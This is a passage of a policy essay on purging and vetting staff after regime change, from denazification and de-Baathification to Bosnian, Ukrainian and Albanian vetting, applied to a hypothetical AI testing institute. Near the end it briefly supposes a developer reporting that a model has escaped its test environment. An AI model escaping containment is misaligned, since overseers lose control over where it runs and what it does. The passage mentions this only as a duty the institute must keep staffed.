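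The dismissals were fast, but they emptied offices and did little to separate a convinced Nazi from a postmaster who had joined to keep his job. American and German officials tried to correct this with the Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism of March 5, 1946. Every adult in the zone had to fill in a form, and about 13 million did, according to Nuremberg.Media's *Denazification Law Enacted* (2021). Public prosecutors sorted the forms and charged people whose memberships or party offices made them suspect. A tribunal then placed each of them in one of five categories:

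1. major offenders
2. offenders, meaning activists, militarists and people who had profited from the regime
3. lesser offenders, who went on probation
4. followers, who usually paid a fine
5. persons exonerated.

Under this design, the tribunals examined people because of their membership and were supposed to judge them on their conduct. But the law presumed guilt from party rank, so a man whose office put him in one of the top two categories had to prove that he belonged in a lower one.

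Germans staffed the tribunals, including former resistance fighters, trade unionists, professional judges and lay judges, according to the AlliiertenMuseum in Berlin. Handing the work to Germans made sense because they knew the language and often the people concerned. But the tribunals needed members with legal or administrative training and no Nazi past, and few Germans had both. German History in Documents and Images' *Preparing for Denazification Hearings [Spruchkammerverfahren] in Nuremberg (February 1, 1947)* adds that the tribunals' bad reputation made recruitment harder.

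The final figures, as of August 1949, come from *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)* (German History in Documents and Images). The editors warn against comparing them closely with figures from the British and French zones, where officials counted differently.

| Stage in the American zone | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the form | about 13,000,000 | |
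| Fell under the law | 3,623,112 | 28% |
| Had a case before a tribunal | 950,126 | 26% |
| Ended in the top two categories | about 23,800 | 2.5% |

Amnesties, mainly for the young and the poor, removed about 2.5 million people from the process. About one in 550 people who filled in the form was classed as an offender or major offender. Nuremberg.Media puts the number found guilty to some degree at roughly 613,000. Historians usually put the number of followers among them at about 485,000, nearly four in five.

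The number of cases explains much of that result. The zone's 545 tribunals averaged more than 1,700 cases each, so a tribunal that worked for three years had to decide more than two every working day. Many people could take only manual work until a tribunal had cleared them, so employers and families pressed for speed. The tribunals generally took the simple cases first and left the serious ones, which needed more evidence, until later. Defendants brought testimonials from priests, neighbours and colleagues, which Germans called *Persilscheine* after a washing powder. A tribunal with two or three cases a day could hardly check them.

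According to AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, by late 1947 officials had downgraded everyone in the second-highest level of presumed guilt to the level of follower. The change required no new evidence about any of these people. It entitled them to an expedited hearing, and from early 1948 the US military government no longer reviewed their cases. Someone whom a tribunal would have sentenced as an offender in 1946 could finish the process in 1948 without even a fine. People with far less to answer for had already received heavier penalties because their cases were heard earlier, and they resented it.

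Another cause, besides the number of cases, was that the American government had shifted its priorities to the contest with the Soviet Union and wanted denazification finished. A programme with 20,000 cases might still have heard the most serious ones before that happened. A reviewer with a long list should therefore start with the most serious cases, even though this produces fewer results in the first months.

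Germans were divided about the process long before the downgrading. In a military government survey of December 1946, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on Public Attitudes toward Denazification (1946-47)*, 34 per cent were satisfied with it and 32 per cent dissatisfied, and satisfaction had declined since the previous November. About 14 per cent thought the tribunals too lenient. A quarter wanted a clearer distinction between activists and followers, which was the very distinction the five categories were supposed to make. (A later West German law let many dismissed officials return to public service.)

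### Membership and rank: Iraq

American planners used denazification as their model in Iraq, according to Mallat and colleagues, but left out the tribunals. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government under L. Paul Bremer, issued its first order, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society*, on May 16, 2003. The order removed two groups from their posts.

Everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party, down to the *firqa*, or group, level, lost their jobs and could never again work in the public sector. Full party members of any rank also lost their posts if they worked in the top three layers of management in a ministry, state company, university or hospital. An ordinary full member could therefore keep a job as a hospital porter but not as a hospital manager.

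The order did mention conduct. It told investigators to assess senior members for crimes and for any threat to coalition forces. By the time they were assessed, these members had already lost their jobs, and the findings could affect only whether they were imprisoned or put under house arrest.

Three weeks later, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Implementation of De-Baathification Order No. 1* (2003) set out a procedure in which military investigators in each ministry interviewed staff, using a standard form, and checked party announcements, colleagues' testimony and records of bonuses for party members. The investigators decided only whether the person had belonged to the party, and at what level. An employee could appeal to a committee of one soldier and two civilians, one of them Iraqi, but only by arguing that the investigators were wrong about the employee's membership.

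The committee could also grant exceptions if the ministry's team asked for one. It had to consider seven factors:

- willingness to denounce the party
- whether the person had been a senior member or only a full one
- exceptional educational qualifications
- having left the party before April 16, 2003
- the support of colleagues and the respect of subordinates
- being indispensable to the coalition, at least for the time being
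- having joined to keep a job or support a family.

None of these criteria directly addressed whether the person had harmed anyone. An engineer who had informed on his colleagues might have had a better chance than one who had protected them, if he was harder to replace. Even a strong case did not guarantee success, and Bremer could overturn the committee's decision either way.

Serious arguments supported the order. John Sawers, a British envoy, reported within days of arriving that ordinary people in Baghdad feared the Baathists would return. American officials had already chosen quite senior party figures as their main partners at the trade and health ministries. Individual hearings for tens of thousands of people could have taken years in a country without a working government. High party rank was also some evidence of active service to the regime, since passive membership was not usually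 enough to reach it.

This argument is much weaker at the *firqa* level, where most of the cases were. Cole (2005), in *De-Baathification Statistics*, relays an interview with Ali al-Lami, a member of the Iraqi commission that later ran the programme. Al-Lami said the order affected no more than 100,000 people, 80 per cent of them at the *firqa* level. If Bremer had drawn the line one rank higher, the order would have covered about 20,000 people. Al-Lami also said that 5,000 members above the *firqa* level were wanted for crimes. On his figures, up to 95,000 of those affected were not wanted for any crime, although some of them may have committed abuses that nobody had investigated.

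Estimates of the number removed vary by a factor of five, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, as Bremer later recalled | about 20,000 | Members of the top four ranks, before the order |
| Bremer, when he announced the order | 30,000 | The highest-ranking members |
| Iraqi commission | 65,000 | Top-level members |
| Al-Lami in 2005 | up to 100,000 | People affected by then |

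The commission's estimate appears in a UK Home Office country note, which puts the party's full membership at 400,000. The intelligence agencies had assumed that the top ranks were about 1 per cent of the party. If the commission was right, the top ranks were roughly 16 per cent of full members, and more than 3 per cent of even the largest estimate that included sympathisers. Bremer was probably removing far more people than he thought. By June 2004 the Education Ministry alone had dismissed 16,149 people, nearly as many as the original estimate for the whole country, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice's *ICTJ Report* (2013). The authorities later ordered many of them back to work.

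*A Bitter Legacy* (2013), a report by the International Center for Transitional Justice based on field research inside the commission, mainly criticises the programme for dismissing people "based on rank, not behavior". The centre advises leaders who lack accurate data to start with more limited measures while they collect it. That advice would have suited Iraq well, where Bremer could have removed the top three ranks at once, suspended *firqa* members only from sensitive posts, and counted those members before deciding what else to do.

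Iraq's parliament replaced the system in January 2008 with the Accountability and Justice Law. Most *firqa* members could return to public service or draw a pension, while those above them generally had to retire. A panel of judges heard appeals. But party rank remained the main criterion, and the centre found that the reforms had not been fully implemented by 2012. By 2010 the rules affected who could run for office as well as who could teach, and the new commission barred about 500 candidates before that year's parliamentary elections.

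How far the order fed the insurgency is still disputed. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad had warned that it would drive 30,000 to 50,000 Baathists underground by nightfall, according to GlobalSecurity's *De-Baathification*. The Middle East Institute's *De-Bathification in Iraq* argues that the process intensified the sectarian tensions behind the violence. Most senior Baathists were Sunni Arabs, and many Sunnis believed the programme was aimed at all of them.

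Bremer's defenders reply that his order was narrow and that Iraqi politicians applied it too widely after they took over. The Middle East Institute dates that handover to September 2003, though Bremer was still explaining the transfer to his staff in December, in the Coalition Provisional Authority's *De-Ba'athification* (2003). The defence has some force, but Bremer himself chose the four ranks and the ban on public employment.

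The effect of the order is also hard to separate from that of dissolving the army, which Bremer did a week later, putting several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. Some insurgents were reacting to that, or to the occupation itself. The station chief's warning was a forecast, and nobody has a count of dismissed officials who took up arms. The order very probably made the violence worse, but nobody can say by how much.

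### Rank: Ukraine and Libya

Viktor Yanukovych fled Ukraine in February 2014 after months of protest in which about a hundred demonstrators died. That autumn parliament passed the Government Cleansing Act. Under its main rule, anyone who had held a listed office for a total of one year during Yanukovych's presidency lost their job and could not return to the civil service for ten years. The act also covered certain people who had been Communist Party officials before 1991, and staff who failed to file a declaration about their own past. The Justice Ministry published the names in an online register, as the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group explains.

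The one-year rule was easy to apply, but it had little to do with guilt. Petro Poroshenko, who was president when the act passed, had served Yanukovych as a minister for about nine months, which was under the threshold, though the act exempted elected officials anyway. A career official who had joined the service long before Yanukovych took office and stayed through his presidency exceeded the threshold.

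Five dismissed Ukrainian civil servants took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. Four had held posts covered by the lustration law, and the fifth had been secretary of a Communist Party division, according to the Kharkiv group. In October 2019 the court ruled unanimously for all five, according to Ukrinform's *Lustration violated rights of Ukrainian officials*. It held that Ukraine had violated their right to respect for private life and that, in three of the cases, Ukrainian courts had taken too long.

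In *Polyakh v. Ukraine* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights objected mainly to the "excessively broad scope and restrictive character" of Ukraine's lustration act. The applicants had lost their careers because they had stayed in their posts under an elected president. Nobody had examined their conduct, or even alleged that any of them had personally undermined democracy or human rights. Lustration laws elsewhere in central and eastern Europe had imposed narrower restrictions, mostly on people who had taken an active part in a totalitarian system, such as secret police collaborators.

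The judges also thought the penalty too heavy for such a weak criterion. Ukraine had combined dismissal, a ten-year ban and immediate publication of the person's name, without showing why a move to a less influential post would not have been enough. The judges were not sure that the act's purpose was legitimate, because it might have been partly revenge on people associated with the previous government. The former party secretary had held his post more than 20 years earlier, and there was no sign that he had since become a danger to democracy.

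A supporter of the act could reply that Ukraine was at war in the east, that corruption under Yanukovych was widespread, and that unreformed courts might have cleared nearly everyone in individual reviews. These are fair reasons to suspend people in sensitive posts during a review, but not to ban people for ten years without one. The court left room for a narrower law, and Mits, in *The Polyakh Case*, reads the decision as implying that lustration is permissible within limits on whom it covers and how long it lasts.

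*Polyakh* also matters for AI bodies in Europe. Britain is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so a minister who dismissed every member of the AI Security Institute appointed under the previous government would have to explain why nobody had assessed them individually. The United States is not a party to the convention.

Libya's rule went further than Ukraine's, covering 42 years rather than four, so it could bar people who had served the regime and later fought it. The Libyan congress passed the political isolation law in May 2013, while armed groups were surrounding ministries to demand it. The law barred people for ten years if they had held any of a long list of posts at any time since Muammar Qaddafi seized power in 1969. Mohamed Magariaf, the president of the congress, resigned within weeks. He had been ambassador to India until he defected in 1980, and then spent three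 decades opposing Qaddafi. Mallat and colleagues conclude that the isolation laws caught too many people, including some who had been especially active in removing Qaddafi, because they defined affiliation with the regime in such general terms.

### Applying the criteria to an AI body

The new leaders of an AI oversight body might be tempted to use similar rules, examining everyone hired under the last government, everyone who once worked at a particular laboratory, or everyone who altered or suppressed a finding. These three rules would have different effects in the hypothetical body of 200 staff.

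Suppose 4 of an oversight body's 200 staff have altered or suppressed a test result. The last government hired 150 of the staff, including 3 of the 4. One developer whose models the body tests once employed 25 of the staff, including 1 of the 4. Twelve managers and senior testers can change a report before it goes out, and 3 of the 4 are among them.

| Criterion | People selected | Who altered or suppressed a result | Who did not |
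|---|---|---|---|
| Hired under the last government | 150 | 3 | 147 |
| Once worked at the laboratory | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Could change a report before release | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Reviewers found signs of an altered or suppressed result | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Choosing staff by hiring date is useless here because it selects three-quarters of the staff and three-quarters of the offenders, as a random draw of the same size would on average. In a young institute the result may be worse, because one government may have hired almost everyone. Staff who stayed would conclude that the next election could end their careers too, and those with job offers from developers would have a reason to accept them early.

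Past employment at the laboratory is a slightly better guide to misconduct, since one in 25 is twice the rate in the body as a whole, but the other 24 have done nothing wrong. Few people can test advanced models, and many of them learned how at a developer, so a ban would exclude much of the available talent. It could also distort the tests if the leadership removed only one laboratory's former staff, because former employees of its competitors would then be judging its models. A past job is a reason to ask about conflicts of interest, which the Commerce Department does not seem to have done with Collin Burns.

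Rank is a much better basis for choosing whom to question than for choosing whom to dismiss. The 12 people who can change a report have the easiest opportunity to soften a result, and reviewing 12 people is manageable. Dismissing all 12 would be as unfair as Ukraine's law, because 9 of them are innocent. The body would also lose its most experienced managers.

Reviewers who choose whom to examine by conduct can start by comparing the original test logs with the final reports for 50 evaluations. At 16 hours each, this takes 800 hours. If the comparison points to five people, investigating them fully at 60 hours each takes another 300. Four investigators working 150 hours a month each could finish in a little under two months, whereas investigating all 200 staff would take 12,000 hours. They might still miss someone who never recorded a bad result, as they do with one of the four staff who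 hid bad results in this example.

It is harder to define an altered or suppressed finding. Reports change when editors correct errors, colleagues persuade a tester that she misread a result, or security officers delete details that could help an attacker. None of these changes is misconduct if the log keeps the original result and the reason for the change. A sensible definition would cover knowingly making the internal record false or incomplete, or hiding a result from someone entitled to see it.

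Staff who followed lawful orders need separate treatment. Staff at the US testing centre who complied with the halt to publication withheld findings from the public. A later government that favoured publication could call this suppression and remove them all, even those who kept full records and passed the results to the officials entitled to receive them. Those staff concealed nothing from their employer, and the people who gave the order were responsible for the decision to stop publishing. The same definition has to apply to a tester who exaggerated a danger to support the old policy and to one who played down a danger in a way the new leadership likes.

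## Running the review and hearing the person concerned

Once a new leadership has defined misconduct and chosen whom to examine, it needs a procedure for deciding each case. OHCHR set one out in its 2006 manual. The manual's main author, the human rights lawyer Alexander Mayer-Rieckh, had worked on the vetting of Bosnia's police, and several of the manual's rules seem to respond to things that went wrong there.

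### From the staff list to the appeal

A commission first registers everyone who works for the institution and records their post, training and career. This can be difficult after a war, because armed groups may have taken people on without paperwork. At an AI testing centre, the payroll would supply most of the names in an afternoon, but it would miss contractors, visiting researchers and staff on loan from other agencies, some of whom may have access to unreleased models. Registration also closes the list, so nobody can add a friend to the staff during the review. A serious lie on the registration form is itself a ground for disqualification.

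The leadership then decides which posts it will keep and what each one requires. If it leaves this until later, the reviewers may spend weeks on someone whose post is about to be abolished. Each post needs a standard of capacity and a standard of integrity, and OHCHR wants the leadership to decide in advance what happens to someone who fails each one. Someone who lacks a skill can retrain and apply again, whereas someone who falsified results may be banned from similar posts for some years or permanently.

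In a review, the commission must show that an employee is unfit, whereas in a reappointment process she must show that she is the best candidate for her own job. If she fails, she generally has no right to a hearing or to go to court. OHCHR therefore reserves reappointment for institutions that are "fundamentally dysfunctional" and unlikely to improve without it.

It also describes a third option, the ordinary disciplinary procedure, as preferable when there are few cases and the institution is willing to reform itself. An AI oversight body with 200 staff in a country with working courts will often meet both conditions. A special panel is easier to justify if the managers who would normally run the disciplinary procedure are themselves under suspicion.

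Investigators gather evidence by person rather than by incident, so separate reports about the same employee end up in one file. They check each item against other sources and treat secret police files with particular caution. OHCHR also suggests publishing the names of staff and inviting the public to send in information. In Bosnia, this brought in more than 4,800 complaints about judges and prosecutors. A disciplinary prosecutor reviewed 4,514 of them and considered 750 well founded, according to Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff. Most of the complaints came from people who had lost a case and alleged no wrongdoing. A developer whose model failed a test is in a similar position, so investigators need to check its complaint about the tester before acting on it.

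The person concerned then receives notice of the case against her, which should be specific enough for her to answer, unlike "concerns about your reliability." If she is accused of deleting a failed test from a report on March 14 before it reached the director, she may have an email in which the director told her to run the test again. Under the manual she is also entitled to see the relevant data, prepare a defence, bring a lawyer, present her own evidence, respond to the commission's, and receive the decision with reasons. Hearings should generally be public. An AI body would have to close some of them, since the evidence may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, but it could still publish an edited decision if she agreed.

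The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning the panel accepts whichever version of events is more likely given all the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but OHCHR considers the lower standard appropriate because losing a job is less severe than criminal punishment. In exceptional cases, the burden of proof may shift to the employee if her unit has a well-known history of human rights abuse.

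A balance of probabilities sets the threshold at 50 per cent, twice the 25 per cent that came from comparing one year of lost work with three. An evaluator whom the panel thinks 40 per cent likely to have hidden a result would keep her job, although the body's interests might favour removing her. Even with this higher threshold, if a panel removes ten people who are each 60 per cent likely to have done what it found, about four are innocent.

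That is a strong reason to make the last step an appeal to a court or another independent body. Once every employee has a final decision, the special process ends and normal personnel rules apply again.

### Who should sit on the panel

OHCHR recommends that the commission be independent of the institution under review, because colleagues may have an interest in covering up what happened. Its members should be respected people with no tie to a political party or a former warring faction. A high-level, independent authority should appoint them after consultation, and nobody should be able to remove them before their term ends with the review. A secretariat with lawyers, project managers and technical experts should prepare the files.

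At an AI body, a panel of three could consist of a retired judge, a specialist in testing models and someone with long experience of public employment. The specialist is the hardest to find, because most people who understand the tests work for the body, for a developer whose models it examines, or for that developer's competitors. A university researcher or an evaluator from another country's institute would have fewer conflicts of interest. The panel should exclude the minister's advisers and anyone who hopes to get a post that a dismissal would open up.

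People may also be reluctant to serve on a panel. In July 2026, Albania's High Judicial Council turned down several former vetting officials who had applied to become appeal court judges, according to *Albania's High Judicial Council Rejects Former Vetting Officials' Bids* (Albanian Daily News, 2026). The article does not give the council's reasons, which may have been good. But specialists in a small field will hesitate to judge people who may later decide whether to hire them. The leadership can reduce this problem by guaranteeing panel members, before they start, a post to return to.

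### Police and judges in Bosnia

Bosnia tried both designs within five years. The war of 1992 to 1995 had left nationalist parties in control of its police and courts, which they used to keep refugees from returning. The UN mission reviewed the police, and councils with Bosnian and international members then ran the reappointment of almost all judges and prosecutors. *Vetting to Prevent Future Abuses* (Mayer-Rieckh 2007), a chapter in Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff's collection, compares the two. Mayer-Rieckh headed the mission's human rights office from 1999 to 2001 and oversaw the start of the police review, so his criticism of it carries some weight.

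| | Police | Judges and prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1999–2002 | 2002–2004 |
| Design | Review | Reappointment |
| People examined | 23,751 on the register; 16,803 passed the first check | About 2,000 applicants for 953 posts |
| Result | 15,786 certified, 481 refused, 228 pending | 878 posts filled; about 30% of incumbents who applied lost theirs |
| Chance to respond | No hearing | Interview and a right to comment on the file |
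| Challenge | Internal panel that could only advise | Written request on narrow grounds; the councils rejected all of them |

The mission refused 481 officers, about 3 per cent of those on whom it reached a final decision. Most of the people who failed the first check were office staff who had no police powers. Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff report that 471 officers failed because of forged school or university diplomas, which would leave only ten refusals for all other reasons, including war crimes. But the 471 and the 481 may count different things, because the mission's final totals do not add up and neither the UN nor the European Union could supply a breakdown by reason.

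One part of the police review gave officers a chance to put things right. Almost 8,000 were living in homes that belonged to people displaced by the war. The mission told them it would not certify them until they had settled the matter. About four in five moved out, nearly all the rest agreed a rent with the owner, and the mission refused to certify only three.

Some of the 30 per cent of judges and prosecutors who lost their posts were competent, but lost to candidates from another ethnic group or because there were fewer posts. The councils cut the number of judges' posts by 29 per cent in the same process and wanted courts to reflect the ethnic make-up of the pre-war population. In the Serb-run part of the country, the share of Serbs among judges and prosecutors fell from 91 to 66 per cent. The councils paid those who lost their posts for six months and did not bar them from applying again.

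Experts from the Council of Europe objected that judges with life tenure were losing their posts without any finding of misconduct, which could set a precedent for political interference. Supporters replied that politicians already controlled the courts, so there was little independence to protect. That reply was stronger for Bosnia than it would be for most AI bodies, because a new minister's dislike of a testing centre's conclusions does not show that the centre is dysfunctional.

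Reappointment also took far more work. About 50 people ran the police review for three years, which works out to roughly 160 registered officers per staff member per year. The councils and their secretariat had more than 140 staff and took 21 months, which works out to about eight applicants per staff member per year. They were redesigning the court system at the same time, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Even with that many staff, they did not investigate every applicant's wartime record, because they had too much other material to process.

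### The missing police appeal

The UN mission refused to certify an officer if there were "grounds for suspicion" that he had committed a war crime. This standard, the same one police would use to open an investigation, is well below the balance of probabilities. The officer could not speak in his own defence before the decision, and a refusal barred him from every police force in the country.

The mission defended the low standard as a compromise between fairness and the urgent need to get war criminals out of the police. The argument was serious because refugees were returning to towns where the local police might include people who had run detention camps. In Stolac, near Mostar, attacks on returning refugees fell considerably after officers with bad records were removed and officers from the minority arrived. But the mission could have acted urgently by making a provisional decision,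 taking an officer's gun and badge at once and hearing his case a month later.

The mission did not set up a panel to look at complaints until early 2002, after UN lawyers in New York advised that some form of appeal was necessary. The panel worked inside the mission and could only send a case back to the police commissioner who had made the original decision. The mission closed that December and shipped its files to the UN archives near New York. The European police mission that took over regarded the matter as finished.

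Some of the officers said that nobody had notified them, others that the mission had never answered their appeals, and a few produced evidence that contradicted the findings. By March 2004 more than 150 had gone to Bosnian courts. Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff report that some judges decided they had no power over a UN decision, while others declared dismissals unlawful and ordered officers back to work. In June 2004 the president of the UN Security Council told Bosnia to enforce the refusals anyway. In November 2005 Paddy Ashdown, the senior international official in the country, was still asking the Council for a way to review the disputed cases. The Council allowed the officers to apply for police jobs again in 2007, but that did not settle whether the findings against them had been right.

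The delay hurt innocent officers most, but it helped guilty ones, who could point to the unfair procedure and avoid discussing what they had done. Five panels, each hearing one appeal a week, could have dealt with all 481 refusals in under two years. Even a smaller effort would have helped if the mission had written its rules into Bosnian law and left the files with a court that could use them.

### Albania since 2016

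Albania's vetting had more safeguards and much more drastic results. Xhepa (2021), an Albanian lawyer, recounts that surveys had found high levels of corruption in the courts and little public trust in them. In 2016 parliament changed the constitution and ordered a re-evaluation of every judge and prosecutor. An Independent Qualification Commission examined whether lawful income could explain the family's assets, whether the person had links to organised crime, and whether the person was professionally competent. An Appeal Chamber heard challenges.

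The commission reviewed roughly 800 people, and more than half left through dismissal, resignation or the end of their mandate. That is a very high share for a review of individuals, and the asset check probably explains much of it. Few people can document every purchase of the past 20 years, so an honest judge with poor records might resign before being questioned, as might a judge who had taken bribes.

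Judges left faster than Albania could replace them. The new councils that had to appoint replacements took more than two years to start work. From 2018, the Constitutional Court went more than two years without enough judges to decide cases, and the Supreme Court shrank to a handful of members while its backlog passed 30,000 cases. Many of the people waiting had never had anything to do with a corrupt judge. The reform may still have been worth it, but parliament could have avoided part of this harm by having the new councils running before the first dismissals.

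Altina Xhoxhaj was one of the Constitutional Court judges who lost their posts. The commission opened her case in November 2017 and sent her its preliminary findings in March 2018, mainly about a 101-square-metre flat that she and her partner owned. After a public hearing, the commission found in June that the couple had not shown enough lawful income to buy the flat and that she had left it out of her declarations for years. The Appeal Chamber upheld her dismissal without a public hearing.

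She lost her case at the European Court of Human Rights in *Xhoxhaj v. Albania* (2021). The Court's *Vetting proceedings leading to dismissal of Constitutional Court judge were fair* (2021) summarises the reasoning. The Court accepted that vetting bodies without serving judges could still be independent tribunals, since keeping colleagues off the panels avoided conflicts of interest. The commission's preliminary findings did not show that it had made up its mind, because it decided only after hearing her. She had known the case against her, had a lawyer and had time to prepare, and the Court considered one public hearing enough.

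Xhoxhaj's strongest objection concerned the burden of proof, which moved to her after the preliminary findings. The majority did not consider this arbitrary in itself. They reasoned that people build up assets over a lifetime, and that her difficulty in explaining the flat was partly her own fault because she had not declared it when she bought it. They said that dismissal, perhaps the most serious disciplinary sanction, needs "very solid evidence", and found that the evidence about her assets met that test. They thought the separate finding that she should have stood aside from a case was poorly reasoned. They also considered the lifetime ban on returning to the justice system proportionate, given how widespread corruption was. Two of the seven judges dissented on most points.

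The contrast with *Polyakh*, where Ukraine lost over much shorter bans, comes mainly from the individual findings. Albania had looked at what Xhoxhaj did.

An AI oversight body could adopt the shift in the burden of proof for only some questions. Reviewers can reasonably ask an evaluator where an unexplained $200,000 came from, since she has the bank statements or can get them, but it would be unreasonable to make her prove that she isn't secretly loyal to the last minister, because no document could show that.

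### Where Albania's procedure failed

The Strasbourg court later found against Albania in several individual cases. In *Thanza v. Albania* (2023), a Supreme Court judge had too little opportunity to dispute the facts in his background check. In *Selimi v. Albania* (2025), another Supreme Court judge had an unfair hearing over alleged contacts with people involved in organised crime. Both concerned the background check, where the accusation comes from other people's information. A judge can usually obtain her own bank records, but she may not know who has linked her to a criminal, or on what basis.

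Other cases concerned the severity of the penalty. The prosecutor in *Sevdari v. Albania* (2022) had made one professional mistake, and her husband had failed to pay tax on a small part of his income. She had not acted in bad faith, and the court thought dismissal and a lifetime ban disproportionate. Albanian Daily News' *European Court Rules Albania's Vetting Dismissal of Former Prosecutor Violated Human Rights* reports that the court reached a similar conclusion about Gentian Osmani, whose only errors were in how he had declared family savings in two years. In *Sevdari*, the court nevertheless said it found no systemic problem with the vetting as a whole.

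A review can fail because of who sits on the panel. Izet Kadana, who had run a local court, lost his post on all three vetting criteria. A member of his appeal panel, Luan Daci, was later convicted of forging the documents that had got him selected, according to the Albanian news report *Nëntë ish-magjistratë të shkarkuar nga vettingu kërkojnë rikthimin në drejtësi*. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Kadana had not been heard by a tribunal established by law. A leadership should therefore vet panel members before they review anyone.

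In Albania, a public commissioner could also appeal against a decision to keep someone. The president of the Supreme Court, Xhezair Zaganjori, lost his post this way in 2019, a year after the commission had cleared him. He had said that he paid for a flat partly with $16,000 from a bank deposit, but the bank's records did not show the withdrawal. *ЕСПЧ не увидел нарушения в увольнении председателя Верховного суда Албании*, on the Ukrainian legal site sud.ua, reports that the European Court of Human Rights declared his complaint inadmissible. Such appeals guard against a panel that protects its friends, but they also prolong the uncertainty for people who have been cleared. An AI body that allows them should therefore set a short deadline, perhaps four weeks.

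The Appeal Chamber's mandate ended in June 2026, and its powers passed to the Constitutional Court. By October, at least nine dismissed judges and prosecutors had asked that court to reconsider their cases, four of whom had won rulings in Strasbourg, according to Albanian Daily News' *Nine Dismissed Magistrates Seek Return to Albania's Justice System* (2026). Albania is in a better position than Bosnia was, because a domestic court has taken over the cases.

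### Access to the file

A right to a hearing is of little use to someone who cannot study the evidence. Tadeusz Matyjek, a member of the Polish parliament, declared that he had never collaborated with the communist secret services. A lustration court found that he had lied, and he lost his seat and was barred from public office for ten years. The official who brought the case had full access to the secret files, but Matyjek could read them only in the court's secret registry. He had to leave his notes there, so he could not use the notes to prepare at home or show them to anyone else.

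In *Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that this was unfair. Because the consequences were severe, the judges treated the case as comparable to a criminal trial and applied equality of arms, under which neither side may have a substantial advantage in presenting its case. They also doubted that a democratic state still had good reason to keep a fallen regime's files secret, unless it could show one in the particular case.

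An AI oversight body has good reason to keep some files secret, because they may describe a weakness in a model that people are using today. But an accused evaluator has often seen that material already, and may have written it. Giving her lawyer access is more difficult, though the body can arrange a security clearance for him or let him work from an edited version. If the evidence comes from an informant whom the government cannot name, British courts sometimes appoint a cleared "special advocate", who argues for the accused person but generally cannot discuss the secret material with her after seeing it. This is better than leaving the evidence unchallenged, but she may be the only person who could spot a mistake in it.

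In the United States, a government can avoid most of this by withdrawing an evaluator's clearance. If her job requires one, she loses the job. The Merit Systems Protection Board can check whether the agency followed its procedures, but not whether its suspicion was justified. Leaders who want others to believe their findings should not withdraw a clearance just because it is easier.

### Dismissal, exposure and confession

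A fair procedure doesn't settle what should happen to someone with a proven tie or offence. The political scientist Roman David tested how different responses affect trust in government. The Czech Republic had relied on dismissal, Hungary on exposure and Poland on confession, which let former secret police collaborators keep their posts if they admitted their past. The three countries differed in many other ways, so simply comparing their levels of trust would prove little.

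David therefore ran an experiment inside national surveys in all three, with about 3,000 respondents in total. Each person read a short story about an official who had worked with the secret police, then said how far they would trust a government that employed such officials. David randomly varied whether the official lost his post, whether his past was exposed and whether he confessed, so differences in the answers should come from these details.

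Dismissal raised trust in the government most, confession raised it less, and exposure alone had little or no effect. Confession also made people more willing to accept the official himself, but dismissal did not.

Respondents judged an invented official whose guilt was certain. A real panel is rarely so sure, and the public may feel differently about a dismissal that a court later overturns. Secret police collaboration is also more serious than most things an AI evaluator might have done. And the audience that matters to a testing centre is mostly developers and other researchers, whom David did not survey. Still, the result on confession is encouraging for leaders who hope to keep a useful employee after she admits an undeclared interest. Publishing her name without deciding anything else seems the worst choice, since it harms her and does little for the government.

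### A timetable for the body of 200

The hypothetical body can review everyone briefly and investigate a few people fully. Two clerks prepare a short file on each of the 200 staff, with a career record and a declaration of outside interests. Four investigators compare test logs with published reports. Two three-member panels read the files. Suppose the log comparison turns up five cases and the declarations another five.

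| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The body completes its staff register, publishes its standards and appoints the panels |
| 3–12 | Each panel reads ten short files a week, starting with the 12 people who can change a report |
| 8 | The investigators finish, and the first five people receive notices |
| 9–12 | These five study their files and prepare their answers |
| 12 | Five more people receive notices because of their declarations |
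| 13–15 | Each panel hears one case a week, until it has heard the first five |
| 17–19 | The panels hear the other five, who have also had four weeks to prepare |
| 20 | The panels issue the last written decisions |
| 21–28 | Staff have four weeks to appeal; a separate panel then hears one appeal a week |

If the panels find against six people and four of them appeal, the process takes 28 weeks. It uses roughly 40 person-months of work, nearly all of it done by outsiders. Removing 40 specialists without a review would lose 720 person-months.

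Giving staff less time to prepare an answer would shorten the review only slightly. If they had one week instead of four, the hearings would end just two weeks earlier, because the panels would still have ten cases to hear. The number of hearings affects the length of the review much more. At two a week, hearings for all 200 staff would take nearly two years, so the panels should hold them only for people who might lose something.

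A reappointment process would be even slower. With two applicants for each post, as in Bosnia, the body would have to assess 400 people. At the Bosnian councils' pace, this would take one person nearly 50 years, and even a tenth of that work would be more than the review requires.

Staff should stay in their posts until a final decision unless there is a specific reason to restrict them, such as a risk that someone will alter the logs. OHCHR makes the general point that an imperfect service is usually better than none. Some of this body's work cannot stop. Somebody has to answer when a developer reports that a model has escaped its test environment, guard the unreleased models the body holds, and finish tests that have a legal deadline, like the one proposed in the American AI Security Act.

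The leadership should therefore list these functions in the first week and name at least two people who can perform each. If only three specialists can test for biological weapons risks and two of them receive notices, the panels should hear those two in different weeks. The body should also have cover from another institute in place before either decision takes effect, an arrangement Albania's courts lacked.

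The other 190 people also need an answer. The panels can send each of them a letter in the week the panel reads that person's file, so most of the staff will know their outcome within three months and can turn down job offers that arrive in the meantime.

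## Detecting hidden loyalties and conflicts of interest

A secret loyalty may leave no trace until the person acts on it, unlike an altered test result, which investigators can find because the original usually survives in a log. Leaders who fear a secret loyalty therefore try to detect it earlier, using evidence such as lie detector tests, old lists of informers or colleagues' suspicions. Any such check will also flag some innocent people, and if very few staff are compromised, most of those flagged will be innocent.

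### What a failed test means

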